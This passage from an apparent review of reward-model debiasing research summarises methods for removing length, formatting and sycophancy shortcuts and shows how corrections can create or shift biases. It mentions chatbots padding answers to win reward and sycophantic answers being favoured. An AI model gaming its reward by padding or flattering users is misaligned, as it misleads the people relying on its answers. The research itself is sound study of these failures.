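When Liu and colleagues computed the weights once, before training, the smaller model scored only 38.5% on the hard pairs, worse than with no repair. Before training, a reward model hasn't learned any shortcuts, so its responses to the edits identify the wrong pairs. The full method updates the weights throughout training, but it still edits only the chosen answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may sometimes remove useful content or leave part of the cue behind.

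#### Limiting information about a named cue

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, use a method similar to adversarial training. They try to reduce the mutual information between the reward model's internal representation of a pair and a named cue, such as which answer is longer. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent. Because nobody can compute it exactly here, a small network learns to guess the cue from the representation, and its success gives an estimate. The reward model then trains on

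preference loss + *λ* × estimated information about the cue

The method greatly reduced the effect of a planted cue. The researchers added training pairs, about 2% of the total, in which an answer with bold text or a list was wrongly labeled better than another. An ordinary reward model then ranked bold answers higher 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the method, these figures fell to 51.2% and 52.0%.

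Leaving out the planted pairs also brought the preferences close to 50%, but it lowered all four reported RewardBench scores by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Li and colleagues conclude that deleting biased examples weakens what a reward model learns. That explanation seems doubtful, because the deleted pairs were only 2% of the data and all had false labels. Perhaps the better answers in RewardBench tend to have more formatting, so the bias helped on that test.

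Length was much harder to remove than the planted formatting. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. One likely reason is that the planted formatting had nothing to do with quality, whereas longer answers often contain more. A model therefore can't easily lose information about length without losing information about content.

Li and colleagues also trained a chatbot with the repaired reward model. Its average score on nine tests was 66.2, compared with 62.8 for the baseline, and its answers were about 10% shorter. About three quarters of the gain came from a single trivia test, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9.

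#### Tying the score to the prompt

The repairs so far require developers to know which surface features to edit or suppress. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead strengthened the connection between the score and the user's request. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from an answer alone. Each of the 20,000 prompts came with four answers by different writers, which share a subject but not a style, so the decoder should learn to rely on the subject.

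The reward model's training then also uses the decoder's reconstruction error. If the preference data alone would give one answer a lead of 0.7 over the other, that lead might grow to 1.0 when the decoder reconstructs the leading answer with less error, and shrink to 0.4 when its error on that answer is larger by the same amount.

The decoder seems to ignore some surface features. Its error was lower for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. But it could not distinguish the answers people had chosen from those they had rejected (48.7%), so it can only supplement the preference data. Adding it raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the chosen answers were slightly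 shorter.

Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for a smaller one. A good answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, which may contain little about the subject of the request. Lu and colleagues turn off the adjustment for the most extreme pairs, but this evidently doesn't solve the problem. The decoder also can't detect an answer that is on topic but false.

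#### A correlation of zero is not enough

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) appear to succeed where Li and colleagues had only modest results. They penalise any correlation between the scores and each of several cues within a batch of training examples. They also require the chosen answer to outscore the other by a larger margin when the two are alike in length, tone and so on, so the model has to use some other difference between them. They call this invariance, because the score should stay the same when only the style changes.

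On RM-Bench, the model's scores were almost uncorrelated with length, tone and sycophancy. Yet it was right on only 46.9% of the hard pairs, so attractive style still seemed to mislead it. This may be because the penalty applies across answers to many prompts, while each hard pair compares two answers to the same prompt.

### How a successful correction can bring the bias back

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this difference matters when developers use a reward model to select answers. They tested a published length correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length over many answers, then subtracts the curve from the scores. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so by the usual test the bias had almost disappeared.

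The researchers then had a small chatbot write 64 answers to each prompt, and measured the correlation separately within each set of 64. These are the averages, where a positive number means that longer answers scored higher:

| Reward model | General prompts, before | General prompts, after | Maths problems, before | Maths problems, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (2023) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 |
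| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 |

The correction worked for the oldest model. On general prompts, three of the four newer models became more dependent on length and now favoured short answers. On maths problems, all four became more dependent on length and favoured long answers.

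A small invented example shows how this can happen. A reward model scores two answers to a simple question and two answers to a request for an essay. It ignores length when comparing answers to the same prompt, but gives higher scores to essays in general. The correction finds that scores rise by one point per 100 words on average, and subtracts that amount:

| Prompt | Length in words | Original score | Corrected score |
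| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple question | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple question | 300 | 1 | −2 |
| Essay | 500 | 6 | 1 |
| Essay | 700 | 6 | −1 |

Across all four answers, the corrected scores have exactly zero correlation with length. But for both prompts, the shorter answer now scores two points higher than the longer one, whereas the two were tied before. The correction has therefore created a length bias in comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which are the comparisons that matter here.

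The difference in score between the two prompts did not affect selection, because selection compares only answers to the same prompt. Preference training doesn't determine that difference either, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. The opposite effect could explain the maths results. If harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, a correction based on all the answers together will add a bonus for length.

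Correcting the scores mostly had a small effect on answer quality. On general prompts, answers picked with the corrected scores beat those picked with the original scores 48.2% to 51.2% of the time, depending on the reward model. The largest loss was on maths, where the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The correction from *One Bias After Another*, which removes a length direction from the model's internal representation, did better. On general prompts, it reduced within-prompt length dependence for all five models and improved the selected answers for four. Some of the same researchers had developed this correction, but the comparison used the same prompts and answers for both methods. The length direction came from long and short answers to the same prompt, which avoids the mistake in the example above.

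#### When another bias takes over

A correction can also remove the bias it targets but strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a chatbot on a reward model's scores, minus a penalty for each token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Neither change occurred when the chatbot was trained without the penalty.

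According to the researchers, reward models already score answers with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" lower, and the penalty discouraged hedges further because they take up words. They did not directly test whether the reward for confidence was the cause. Confidence also rose by only four points, which doesn't by itself explain the 15-point drop in accuracy. The penalty may have been strong enough to damage the chatbot in other ways. The experiment used one chatbot and one reward model, and the weaker penalty had no clear effect on accuracy.

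Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or overcorrects, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can improve one chatbot and harm another because the two chatbots produce different answers for it to choose from. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough to rule out these failures. They recommend trying a correction on at least two different chatbots, then measuring the answers' correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy.

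### When the cue is part of the merits

Even a correction that works as intended can make predictions worse, because some cues carry real information. Suppose a reward model can correctly judge 800 of 1,000 pairs by their content but can't distinguish the better answer in the other 200. If the longer answer is better in 65% of those, a model that uses length gets 130 of them right, and a model that can't use it gets about 100 by guessing. Removing length therefore lowers accuracy by about three percentage points. The correction may still be worthwhile if developers will use the scores to train a chatbot, since the chatbot can learn to pad its answers until length no longer predicts quality.

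A correction meant to remove shortcuts can easily penalize real merits too. Ye and colleagues' list of features includes length and sycophancy, but also GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness. If the penalty applies to all of them, as the paper suggests, it penalizes the reward model for giving higher scores to more helpful answers.

Cues can also be correlated with faults that developers want to avoid. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 chatbot answers to people whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong in a personal dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, adjusting for the chatbot and the post. Penalising length could therefore favour sycophancy here, although sycophancy did not clearly increase in the training experiment.

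The same difficulty arises with courts. Some violations, such as prison overcrowding, are concentrated in certain countries. A network that must hide the country may also have to hide the overcrowding, which is a legitimate ground for finding a violation. When Santosh and colleagues trained a network to hide only the country, its macro-F1 for predicting which articles the Court would find violated fell from 58.4 to 56.4. The network may have lost a shortcut or information about the merits, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

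Developers of reward models can subtract only part of the estimated effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying several fractions and having judges who don't share the reward model's preferences rate the resulting answers. If a partial correction improves the answers and the full one makes them worse, the full correction removed too much. If every fraction makes them worse, the reward model was probably using length as a sign of something that matters.
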